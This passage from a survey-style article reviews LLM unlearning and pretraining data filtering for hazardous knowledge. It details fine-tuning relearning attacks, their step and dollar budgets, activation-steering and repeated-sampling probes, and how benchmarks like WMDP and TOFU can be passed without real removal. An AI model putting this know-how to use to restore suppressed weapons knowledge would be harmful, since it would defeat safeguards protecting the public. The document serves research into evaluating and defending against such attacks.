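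Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to make unlearning more resistant to attack by using more of the developer's compute. Their central experiment used as its standard an "oracle", a small model that had never learned the forget-set material. They trained two other models to copy the oracle's outputs, one starting from weights that already contained the material and the other from random weights. Both ended up matching the oracle's outputs almost exactly, so a tester who could only ask questions could hardly have told the three models apart.

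Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned all three on the forgotten material. The student with the old weights relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the oracle. R was close to 1 for the student that started from random weights and well below 1 for the other, although the two had behaved almost identically before this fine-tuning.

The remedy is therefore to apply an ordinary unlearning method, which may only suppress the knowledge, and then train a fresh model to imitate the result, a process called distillation. The new model learns from the old one's outputs, so it picks up the old model's behavior after unlearning without inheriting the weights where the knowledge was hidden. If those outputs still contain hints of the knowledge, though, the new model could presumably learn from them.

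The drawback is that the developer has to train a model again, which unlearning was supposed to avoid. A compromise that takes less compute is to damage the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them, then repair the model by distillation. A member of the team has since written that enough damage seems to be necessary for robust unlearning but does not guarantee it. He also observed that companies already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so those companies would avoid much of the extra cost.

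He went further and suggested that the search for unlearning that is robust and needs little compute may be misguided, because a network's abilities share too much of its structure. Sondej and Yang's CIR is some evidence against this, but it worked from a list of facts to remove, whereas Lee and colleagues wanted to remove a whole domain. The evidence from Lee and colleagues is also small in scale. As O'Brien and colleagues note, it covers only models of at most 500 million parameters and attacks of at most 500 steps.

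### Attack budgets side by side

In an appendix, O'Brien and colleagues collected the fine-tuning budgets of earlier studies that tried to bring out hazardous biology knowledge in models with at least 1 billion parameters. Besides work already described, they included studies from 2024 and 2025 by Fan, Hu, Sheshadri, Qian and Muhamed, each with colleagues. A batch is the number of examples the model processes in each step. The last column multiplies batch size by steps, which gives the maximum number of examples, counting repeats, that an attack could have used.

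| Study | Most distinct examples | Largest batch | Most steps | Batch × steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 4 | 1,470 | 5,880 |
| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 4 | 1,570 | 6,280 |
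| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 32 | 398 | 12,736 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The largest attack in the table could have used 5,000 times as many examples as the smallest. The table isn't a reliable ranking of safeguards, though, and O'Brien and colleagues call the comparison rough. The number of examples processed per step varies so much that Łucki and colleagues' 3,000 steps processed fewer examples than 50 of Qi and colleagues' steps would have. An example might be a single question or a long passage from a biology paper. The studies also used different models and training settings.

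The columns give maximums that may come from different experiments, so their product may exceed any attack that a team ran. They also record how long the attackers trained, which can be much longer than they needed to. O'Brien and colleagues mention Qi and colleagues as an example. Some entries have changed over time. The table gives 500 steps for TAR, but the first version of that paper claimed resistance for up to 5,000.

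The biggest difficulty in interpreting an attack budget is that its meaning depends on whether the attack succeeded. A small budget is more notable for a successful attack, because it sets a low upper limit on the number of steps needed for recovery, while a large budget is more notable for a failed one. The 16 steps reported by Che and colleagues, whose attack succeeded, are therefore not directly comparable to the 10,000 steps reported by O'Brien and colleagues. The models in the O'Brien study largely withstood the attack, and their developers had filtered the subject out of the pretraining data.

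### The price of 300 million tokens

Ten thousand steps sounds like a lot, so it helps to convert it into hardware and money. The models that O'Brien and colleagues attacked have 6.9 billion parameters, and the attack used about 300 million tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the training of a language model at 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 for making the prediction and 4 for working out how to change the weights:

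6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

An accelerator that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 31,000 seconds, or roughly nine hours.

O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours. They ran four attacks, and it is not clear whether the 17 hours cover one or all four. The estimate is about right if they cover all four, but if they cover only one, the hardware ran at about a quarter of the assumed speed, which is plausible for a small research job. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an undated forum essay, puts the cost of the 10,000 steps at about $200.

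Pretraining these models took 550 billion tokens, over 1,800 times as many as the attack. The attack is therefore far below the threshold Tamirisa and colleagues set, a "significant fraction" of pretraining. Although it is the largest in the table, a student could afford to run it.

Costs would be higher for larger models. Fine-tuning a model with a trillion parameters, all of them active, on the same number of tokens would take about 145 times as much computation, or roughly $29,000 at the same price per operation, before allowing for the difficulty of running so large a model. But nobody knows whether the number of tokens would stay the same. The forum essay's author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size, and called the number of steps a larger model would need "anyone's guess".

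### Whom such a budget would stop

An attacker needs data as well as compute, and the data may be harder to get. The attack used two passes over a collection of specialist biology papers, which researchers can access only by applying to the creators of WMDP. Someone without access would have to assemble a similar collection, which takes time and enough knowledge of biology to choose the papers. But the difficulty of getting this data offers no protection if fine-tuning on harmless text also breaks the safeguard, since anyone can get harmless text. A developer who states an attacker's budget in training steps should therefore also state what data the attacker trained on.

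An attacker needs less skill than one might expect. Qi and colleagues did well with a standard fine-tuning program that thousands of people already use. They needed expertise to work out why TAR resisted some attacks, but an attacker who reads their paper doesn't have to repeat that work. Failed attempts also raise the expected cost. If each attempt costs $200 and has a one-in-five chance of success, the expected cost is $1,000, plus the attacker's time.

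Requiring a budget of this size might stop someone who is merely curious, and it would prevent users from accidentally removing a safeguard while adapting a model for ordinary use, but it would not stop a funded group. Qi and colleagues count protection against accidental removal as real progress, provided that developers don't present it as protection against determined attackers.

The budget can also matter more when a company keeps the weights and sells fine-tuning as a service. The company can limit the number of steps, inspect the data, charge for every attempt and close an account that keeps trying, although Qi and colleagues warn that such monitoring may be difficult. With open weights, none of these limits apply, and only the first successful attacker has to do the fine-tuning, because he can publish the restored model for everyone else to download. Tamirisa and colleagues point out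 that developers cannot "unrelease" open weights, so a safeguard that someone breaks next year will stay broken in every copy already in circulation.

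## What benchmarks and papers now measure and report

Most of the attack budgets above come from studies designed to break a safeguard. Researchers who propose a new unlearning method usually report benchmark scores, which often involve no attacker. In *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined 72 papers from 2024 in one public collection. In 82% of them, researchers asked the model separate sets of questions about what it should have forgotten and what it should have kept. TOFU or WMDP was used in 31% of the papers.

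### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP score

TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because these authors appear nowhere else, researchers can easily train a reference model on only the authors it should know. TOFU's forget-quality score compares the unlearned model with this reference, and a utility score measures how well the unlearned model still answers other questions.

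*MUSE* (2024) tests unlearning on news articles and books, and *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (2024) lists the six criteria MUSE uses. Two of them cover what the model remembers. Testers give the model the opening of a passage it was meant to forget and compare its continuation with the original, and they ask it questions about the content. GPT-4 wrote the questions and was told that common knowledge alone should not be enough to answer them. The third criterion is whether there are signs that the text was in the training data, and the fourth is performance on the retain set. The last two are whether the method still works on larger forget sets and after a series of unlearning requests.

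WMDP is scored by multiple-choice accuracy, alongside MMLU. It has no reference model retrained without the forget set, so a low score supports only the claim that the model does not express the tested knowledge. TOFU and MUSE include such a reference and can test whether an unlearned model is equivalent to it, at least for small forget sets. But their forget sets are added to the model by fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger warned can make unlearning look more robust.

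### Small changes to the questions

Thaker and colleagues altered the benchmarks' questions in ways that should not have mattered. In one test, they replaced a random wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in WMDP's forget texts. They left out questions containing "NOT" or "EXCEPT", where the new option might have been correct. The original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the altered questions, but the RMU version's accuracy fell by 28%, to near chance. A variant of RMU with additional adversarial training did worse than chance in every category.

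RMU's good MMLU score therefore held only for questions that didn't mention the forgotten subject. This fits Shone and Dunlap's later finding that text about the subject set off a disruptive response inside unlearned models.

Thaker and colleagues also joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to be forgotten and one about an author to be kept. A retrained model made up an answer to the first and answered the second correctly. A model trained to refuse refused both. ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions, classified the pair as permitted and answered both correctly. Joining the questions changed the answers much less under gradient ascent, though those answers were worse to begin with.

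Two further results show how easily a method can fit the test. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searched each question and answer for the forgotten authors' names and returned a refusal if it found one. It blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions without changing the model. They also found that ECO's classifier for WMDP relied on the word "college", which appeared in the headings of many MMLU questions but not in those of WMDP. Without the headings, it classified only 37% of questions correctly, worse than random guessing.

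Thaker and colleagues concluded that these benchmarks are "limited measures of progress in the best case" and can be "actively misleading". The experiments support this well because they assume only ordinary users asking ordinary questions. They show that a method can score high without removing the information, and that a high score can hide damage. They don't show that scores are useless for comparing methods, and gradient ascent's stability suggests that a better set of questions might just rank the methods differently.

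### Questions that mix forgotten and retained material

Several of the same researchers built a benchmark for this problem, *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025). It combines forget and retain questions for four existing benchmarks and scores answers with ROUGE, which measures how much of a reference text's wording an answer reproduces. On Harry Potter, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.311 when asked a retain question alone and 0.142 when a forget question came with it. Across the Harry Potter and celebrity benchmarks, scores on the retained part typically fell by a factor of two to three.

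That drop has no control, because Hu and colleagues give no score for the original model on the combined questions. The reference text was the original model's answer to the retain question alone. The original model might also say less about each question when it has two to answer, so unlearning may explain only part of the drop. Hu and colleagues call the metric "far from perfect" for these questions.

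Their version of the swapped-option test does have a control. They drew the replacement term at random from a list of keywords, and the RMU model's MMLU accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The accuracy of the gradient ascent and NPO models changed by less than 2 points. RMU's drop was smaller than with "SARS-CoV-2", which suggests that term was an unusually disruptive choice.

*BLUR* also supplies texts for benign fine-tuning, at three levels of relatedness to the forgotten subject. None of the texts contain the answers. For the NPO model that had unlearned Harry Potter, overlap with the original answers rose from 0.280 to 0.492 after training on paragraphs about the character, to 0.334 after general text about wizards and magic, and to 0.286 after the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum". Hu and colleagues write that relearning raised the score for every dataset and method, but their results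 show that the filler text lowered it for all three methods on the celebrity benchmark.

On WMDP, training on the filler text raised the NPO model's score from 0.080 to 0.146. The filler was lorem ipsum, which contains nothing about virology, so it is very unlikely to have restored that knowledge. The unlearned model had been producing very improbable text, and further training may have brought back some ordinary wording, which ROUGE would count as recovery.

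*DUSK* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning when the same fact appears in both the forget set and the retain set. Under the retraining standard it uses, the model should keep the shared fact and lose only what was unique to the forget set. None of the nine methods it evaluated did this reliably.

### Asking the same question many times

A chatbot normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Benchmarks usually take the most probable token every time, which hides any answer that is merely likely. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, proposed scoring the most revealing of k sampled answers:

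leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)]

Each S is an answer's score, from 0 for no leak to 1 for a full one, and E is the average over repeated draws. This applies the earlier point about repeated attacks to ordinary prompts. To reduce noise, the researchers sampled n = 200 answers to each question. If c of them leak and every answer scores either 0 or 1, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 4 of the 200 answers leak, a user who asks once has a 2% chance of seeing the secret, while a user who asks 50 times has a 69% chance.

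The table gives their results on TOFU for a 1-billion-parameter model, with no restriction on which tokens it could sample.

| Model | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.288 | 0.723 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.558 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.447 | 0.622 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

NPO's score rises from 0.206 with one answer to 0.745 with 128, but the retrained model, which was never trained on the answers, also reaches 0.622 because some answers, such as an author's field of study, are easy to guess in 128 tries. The gap between the two models is a better measure of what NPO failed to remove. It grows from 0.037 for one answer to 0.123 for 128, so repeated sampling does expose leakage that a single answer misses, though less than the rise in NPO's raw score. Guessing is an even bigger problem with multiple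 choice, where a model picking at random among four options would be right at least once in 16 tries 99% of the time.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, samples answers during unlearning, adds the most revealing ones to the forget set and trains against them. The resulting model scores far below the retrained model, which is good evidence that it does not express the forgotten information but also means that it is not equivalent to a retrained one. As Thaker and colleagues pointed out, TOFU tests models on the training questions or reworded versions of them, so the result also provides little evidence about new kinds of questions.

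Leakage on TOFU depended heavily on a setting called top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens. With a strict limit, repeating a question revealed almost nothing more. A company can enforce this limit on its own service, but anyone running an open-weight model can change it.

### Indirect and reversed questions

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduced SUITE, which tests each forgotten fact with three kinds of question. For example, a direct question about the Challenger disaster is how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart. The reverse question is which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. The indirect question, which leaves out the name, is how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred.

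Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them gets the model to reveal it. Peleg and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to forget 25 facts about the disaster, using only direct questions. After RMU, the model revealed 4% of the facts when asked only direct questions, 80% when indirect questions were added, and 100% when reverse questions were added too. After NPO, the figures were 16%, 28% and 96%.

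The 80% figure is the most informative because the model has to supply the number itself to answer the indirect question about Challenger. Someone who had forgotten the number could still guess the answer to the reverse question, because only two space shuttles were lost. Testing a model that never learned these facts would show how much guessing contributes.

SUITE also tests knowledge the model should keep, including facts about the shuttle Challenger that don't concern the disaster and other uses of the name, such as the Challenger Deep in the Pacific. The model answered 44% of the questions about the shuttle before RMU and none after.

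Some of these failures came from the training questions rather than the methods. When Peleg and colleagues trained with reverse questions and a wider range of retain questions, the share of facts that NPO left exposed fell from 96% to 12%, while RMU's share stayed at 100%. Their own method, JensUn++, left one fact exposed after the narrower training and none after the wider training. It teaches the model to reply, for example, that it is "unable to verify this information". Researchers can use SUITE to show that a model doesn't state a fact in response to many more questions than before, but a refusal still doesn't show that the weights have lost the fact.

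### What OpenUnlearning standardized

As tests multiplied, papers became harder to compare because each used its own code and selection of scores. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) brought nine unlearning methods, 16 metrics and the benchmarks TOFU, MUSE and WMDP into one software package. It includes stress tests based on relearning, quantization and reading the model's internal activations. They also released more than 450 models for others to examine.

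They used some of these models to test the metrics themselves. Thirty models had learned the facts in a forget set and another 30 had not, so a good metric should give the first group higher scores. When one model from each group was compared, simple ROUGE scores were higher for the model that had learned the facts in 79% of pairs. TOFU's truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, was higher for that model in 95% of pairs.

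A metric should also not approve a model whose knowledge comes back quickly. Dorna and colleagues retrained models on the forget set and calculated

r = (gain of the never-taught model) / (gain of the unlearned model)

with values above 1 counted as 1. If the same training raises the never-taught model's score by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, r is 0.4. The unlearned model relearned faster, so the metric was wrong to pass it. Truth ratio managed only 0.43 on this test. The best metric overall was extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a tester must supply before the model completes the rest. Membership inference separated the two groups well but proved unreliable under quantization and relearning.

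Dorna and colleagues then ranked eight unlearning methods on TOFU, allowing each 27 tuning trials. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52, while a retrained model scored 0.58. The ranking combines scores for memorization, privacy and utility but not the stress tests, so RMU could come second even though earlier attacks had easily undone it. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that other ways of combining the scores give very different rankings, and that researchers haven't agreed on which metrics to use for choosing a model and which for the final evaluation.

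### How seven recent method papers describe success

Tests of this kind do not oblige authors to change their vocabulary. The following sample of papers proposing new methods covers November 2025 to September 2026. It includes RULE and JensUn++, along with these five:

- Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, train a model to spread its probability evenly over the options in multiple-choice questions.
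- Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, look for directions in the activations that mark a particular person and train the model to suppress them.
- Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *KUDA*, push the activations for unwanted knowledge away from their original values, in layers chosen for their role in storing facts.
- Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, change the activations only in directions where they normally vary little.
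- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, average the weights of several unlearned models to save on tuning.

A dash in the table means only that the paper's abstract does not mention the item.

| Paper | Date | Words for success | Attack or probe | Attacker's budget | Limit or cost acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Nov 2025 | "effectively removing knowledge" | probing questions | — | — |
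| Reisizadeh and colleagues | Nov 2025 | "no information leakage" | repeated sampling | 128 answers per question | on MUSE, best at most values of k but not all |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Jan 2026 | "true erasure" | prompts about the person, early probability of the name | — | some models only hide the knowledge |
| Fang and colleagues | Feb 2026 | "near-complete removal" | — | — | utility loss of 3.1% on MUSE and 1.7% on WMDP |
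| Xiao and colleagues | May 2026 | "substantially improved resistance" | fine-tuning on some facts, testing on others | 80% of the forget set | changes may spread beyond the chosen directions |
| Peleg and colleagues | Jul 2026 | "proper refusals" | reworded, reverse and indirect questions | 45 questions per fact | — |
| Yang and colleagues | Sep 2026 | "delete", "Erasing Quality" | — | — | — |

This is a small sample, not a full count, so it cannot show how common each wording is. Thaker and colleagues surveyed 72 papers but counted benchmarks rather than wording. The sample does show that claims of removal continued into 2026 alongside claims of resistance.

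Mahmood and colleagues make the strongest claim. They criticize earlier work for confusing suppression with removal, and say that their method leaves the knowledge "completely removed" from the weights. They diagnose "true erasure" when the model names the person in at most 5% of its replies and a score based on the name's probability early in the reply is below 1. This rule, which they call a "descriptive heuristic", measures how strongly the model tends to produce the name. It does not show that the weights hold no information about the person.

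The method also makes the claim doubtful because it trains only added LoRA weights to imitate refusals. Unless the developer merges these into the original weights, a user could remove them and recover the original model. Mahmood and colleagues also write that non-reasoning models show true erasure regardless of size, but their table classes one of the four as merely hiding the knowledge.

Fang and colleagues define unlearning as matching a retrained model and describe their result as removal. But they explain the mechanism as "weakening the ability to associate with the target knowledge", which could equally describe suppression. Yang and colleagues focus on the developer's effort. Their method makes choosing settings 2.4 to 3.3 times as efficient, but that figure doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to recover the knowledge.

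### A resistance claim in detail

Xiao and colleagues come closest to the claim of bounded resistance. They give an explanation much like Sondej and Yang's: unlearning mostly alters the directions in which activations vary most, and an attacker's training quickly reverses those changes. In their approximate model, the share of the change that the attack reverses in direction k is

1 − exp(−c · σ_k² · T)

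where σ_k² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If one direction has a thousandth of the variance of another, an attacker needs a thousand times as many steps to reverse the same share of the change. Xiao and colleagues therefore aim their changes at the low-variance directions, which they call minor components.

They write that these changes survive "under any bounded budget", which is more than the formula implies, because a thousand times a small number of steps is still a finite number. They also argue separately that an attacker's updates in these directions cancel out across examples, but both arguments rely on simplified models of training. The formula is better evidence for an increase in the steps an attacker needs than for permanent loss.

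Their experiments follow Deeb and Roger's design. On cybersecurity questions, the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6%. An existing unlearning method called MLP Breaking lowered this to 27.3%, but the attack brought it back to 55.8%. Adding Sondej and Yang's CIR reduced the score after attack to 37.2%, and adding the new method as well reduced it to 31.6%. Without CIR, the new method reduced the score after attack only to 52.0%.

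Xiao and colleagues also report how far the attack raised each score. The new method looks even better on that measure, cutting the rise from 17.0 points with CIR alone to 5.7 with both methods. But about half of that improvement comes from the model with both methods having a higher score before the attack, 25.9% compared with 20.2% for CIR alone. The scores after the attack measure what an attacker ends up with, and they were 37.2% with CIR alone and 31.6% with both.

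### What a reader should now expect

In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the literature up to mid-2026 and concluded that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves "true forgetting", which they define as equivalence to retraining. They also argued that the evidence a developer needs depends on the threat. Suppression may be enough to stop a model reproducing copyrighted text under normal conditions, but hazardous knowledge calls for much stronger evidence.

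Taken together, these tests and their weaknesses suggest what a report on an unlearning method should contain:

1. Access: whether the attacker can only send prompts, can fine-tune the model through a company's service, or has the weights. Shankar and colleagues say that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts.
2. Attack classes: which kinds of question, training, rounding and activation editing the testers tried. Success against direct questions said little about indirect ones in SUITE.
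3. Budget: the attacker's data, training steps or tokens, compute and attempts. For prompts, this includes the number of answers per question and the sampling settings.
4. Tuning of the attacks: how many settings the testers tried and whether they adapted the attack to the method. A method that gets 27 tuning trials has an unfair advantage over an attack that gets one.
5. Comparison: the score of a retrained or never-taught model under the same test. Without one, *Leak@k* would have made NPO look much worse than it was.
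6. Utility loss: the damage to general ability, to neighboring subjects and to harmless questions that mention the forgotten one.
7. Uncertainty: the number of test questions, the spread over random seeds and the worst run as well as the average.

Few papers could include every test for every threat. But if developers state what access they assume an attacker has and which attacks they didn't test, readers can judge whether the evidence applies to their own case.

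Xiao and colleagues' abstract claims "substantially improved resistance to relearning attacks". Their cybersecurity results allow a more precise version:

An attacker with full access to the weights fine-tuned the unlearned Llama-3.1-8B on 80% of the forgotten cybersecurity questions. Accuracy on the other 20% rose from 25.9% to 31.6%. It had been 57.6% before unlearning. Unlearning lowered the model's MMLU score from 65.1% to 64.7%.

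A complete claim would also give the number of training steps, the attack settings tried, the results for different seeds and the score of a model never taught the material after the same training. The number of questions matters too. Xiao and colleagues filtered WMDP in the same way as Sondej and Yang, who were left with 203 cybersecurity questions. A fifth of that is about 40 questions, and a score of 31.6% on that many has a standard error of roughly 7 percentage points. If the test used a single split of that size, the 5.6-point advantage over CIR alone could be due to chance.

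## Filtering and separating knowledge during pretraining

Relearning attacks succeed because an unlearned model's weights still hold something that an attacker can use. Pretraining data filtering avoids this by removing the chosen material before the model trains on it. Developers were already filtering web text for toxic language, and the failures of unlearning gave them a reason to filter out hazardous knowledge too. Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that once a base model has a capability, "it is extremely hard to remove it". In a blog post about *Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, EleutherAI, one of the two organizations behind the paper, explains that it was thinking of open-weight models, whose use developers can't monitor.

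If a filter removed every targeted document before pretraining, the resulting model would be the retrained reference itself, and the developer would need only one pretraining run. Real filters miss some documents, so researchers still have to measure what the model learned and how much work an attacker would need to teach it the rest.

### What *Deep Ignorance* filtered and tested

O'Brien and colleagues, at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, released their paper in August 2025 and presented it at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They wanted a model with little knowledge of the biology behind biological weapons, and they used the WMDP biology questions as a proxy for that knowledge.

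O'Brien and colleagues used a two-stage filter. First, a language model listed the key terms in the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Software then searched every pretraining document for those terms and passed the 91.58% that contained fewer than two. This search took almost no computation. In the second stage, a small classifier estimated whether each remaining document contained the unwanted material. The researchers had trained the classifier on about 198,000 labeled examples, and running it took 0.83% of the computation used to train a model.

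They used the classifier only in the final phase of pretraining, and only in one of two filters. In the main phase, they removed every document that the word list flagged (8.42%), because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little. The final phase was shorter and used selected, higher-quality text. There, the "strong" filter again removed every flagged document (9.36%), while the "weak" filter kept flagged documents that passed the classifier and removed 4.96%.

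O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered data and one on all of it, using the same number of tokens for each. They stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so none of the models could compete with other open models of that size. They also found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, which makes 50% less impressive than it looks. They therefore made two stricter tests. One keeps the 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and scores the text of each answer separately, as Shone and Dunlap later did.

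Before any attack, the filtered models scored at chance on the second test. They did much worse than the unfiltered model on multiple choice, though models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on harmful text, did slightly worse still. O'Brien and colleagues saw no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

The bigger difference appeared under fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues ran the attack whose cost was calculated in an earlier section, which takes 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. They ran it four times, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. The filtered models resisted better than the others in every comparison but one, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over earlier safeguards. Benign fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores.

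In the abstract, O'Brien and colleagues claim "substantial resistance" up to a stated number of steps and tokens. They also write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and that other attacks would probably bring out more knowledge than theirs did. But they also claim in the abstract that filtered models "lack internalized dangerous knowledge". Scores at chance on one proxy test do not establish that the knowledge is absent, although absence is more plausible for a model trained on little of the material than for one trained to suppress it.

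### Where the filtered models failed

One of the attacks changed the models' activations instead of their weights. Using 32 practice questions, O'Brien and colleagues searched for a fixed disturbance to the activations at several layers that made a model answer correctly. They then applied it while the model answered other questions. This worked surprisingly well on the multiple-choice test, but not when the model had to rate each answer separately. They suspect that the disturbance led the model to use tricks for choosing between options. The failure on the second test supports this, since a model that had recovered the facts should have improved on both tests, but they did not investigate further.

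The filtered models could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had another model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each hard for a non-expert to answer alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking, unlike filtering, stopped models from using the abstract but quickly failed under fine-tuning. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted either attack alone, but no combination of defenses held when the attacker first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

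O'Brien and colleagues also tested an idea much like Roger's, training a model on false versions of the facts. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with either subtle or glaring errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. The corrupted papers did not help and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

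Filtering seems to work better for some problems than others. Two other groups trained models on data without toxic or harmful text and found that, after safety training, these models were sometimes less resistant to hostile prompts than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering is better at limiting a model's knowledge than its propensities. A model needs particular documents to learn how to engineer a virus, but it can be rude using ordinary words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviors.

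### Anthropic's smaller effect

In the same month, Anthropic described its own filtering experiment, which targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on harmful questions "by 33% relative". Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8.

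The 2.9-point drop is well outside the stated error of 0.4 points, but it is small, and the filtered model still had two-thirds of the measured knowledge. The unfiltered model had little of this knowledge, so there was little for the filter to prevent. Chen and colleagues somewhat overstate this result when they conclude that they could "effectively separate harmful from harmless data".

The work of Chen and colleagues is more informative about how filters fail. They tried six ways of recognizing harmful text, from matching a list of names to asking a large language model about each document. They had no labeled examples for comparing these methods, so they had models write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on these examples but was too expensive to run over the whole training set, so they used a small fine-tuned classifier that did nearly as well. They also tried using the larger model as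 a second check on the classifier, but this combined filter slightly increased the trained model's score on the harmful questions. They suggest that real web pages differ from the artificial test documents. A filter's accuracy on a convenient test set may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a model.

Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for later work, so their result supports only claims about how the model answers when no one is attacking it.

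### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is crude, because a harmless article may contain one hazardous paragraph. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead, because a model can learn a lot from fragments. They cite the early example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that picked up basic French from English web pages that only occasionally quoted a French sentence.

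The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, too few to test for dangerous abilities, so the experiments used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to preserve. A classifier marked each medical token in the training data. In one version, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces each marked token, so the token never reaches the model.

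The filtered models with 1.8 billion parameters scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams. In a written answer to a health question, one said that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". Performance in other subjects did not drop noticeably, except slightly in biology. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced biology performance less than filtering documents did.

Rathi and Radford report a "7000× compute slowdown" for their largest filtered model. They measured its error on medical text and estimated that an unfiltered model could do equally well with less than a seven-thousandth of the computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. But the computation for efficiently trained models grows roughly with the square of their size, so their largest model should have needed only about 870 times as much as their smallest. The factor of 7,000 therefore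 seems to come from extrapolating well below the smallest model they trained, which makes the exact number less reliable than the ranking of the two methods.

Filtering could make a model worse at refusing to discuss a subject, because it may need to understand the subject to recognize questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model, which had never seen the medical tokens, refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused other questions no more often. The document-filtered model refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model had probably learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough for refusing a whole field. It was poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily allow questions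 on neurology while blocking those on infectious disease.

### Gradient routing with selective gradient masking

Every filter depends on labels, so the model still learns from hazardous documents that were not labeled. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to reduce this problem. The developer trains on all the data but steers what the model learns about the unwanted subject into a few chosen weights, then deletes those weights after training.

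Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. It was the work of Anthropic's fellowship program and appeared in December 2025. To remove biology, for example, it proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of every layer for biology. In one of the experiments, this was 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads, the components that carry information between words. The other weights are for everything else.
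2. A classifier sorts the training data into text that is clearly about biology, text that clearly isn't, and text that it leaves unlabeled.
3. On biology text, the model uses all its weights to predict the next token. The software works out how each weight should change, then sets the changes to the general weights to zero. Only the reserved weights learn.
4. On text that clearly isn't about biology, the software switches off the reserved weights, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
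5. On unlabeled text, training proceeds normally and any weight can change.
6. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The step for biology text amounts to

θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η · ∇L

θ_general ← θ_general

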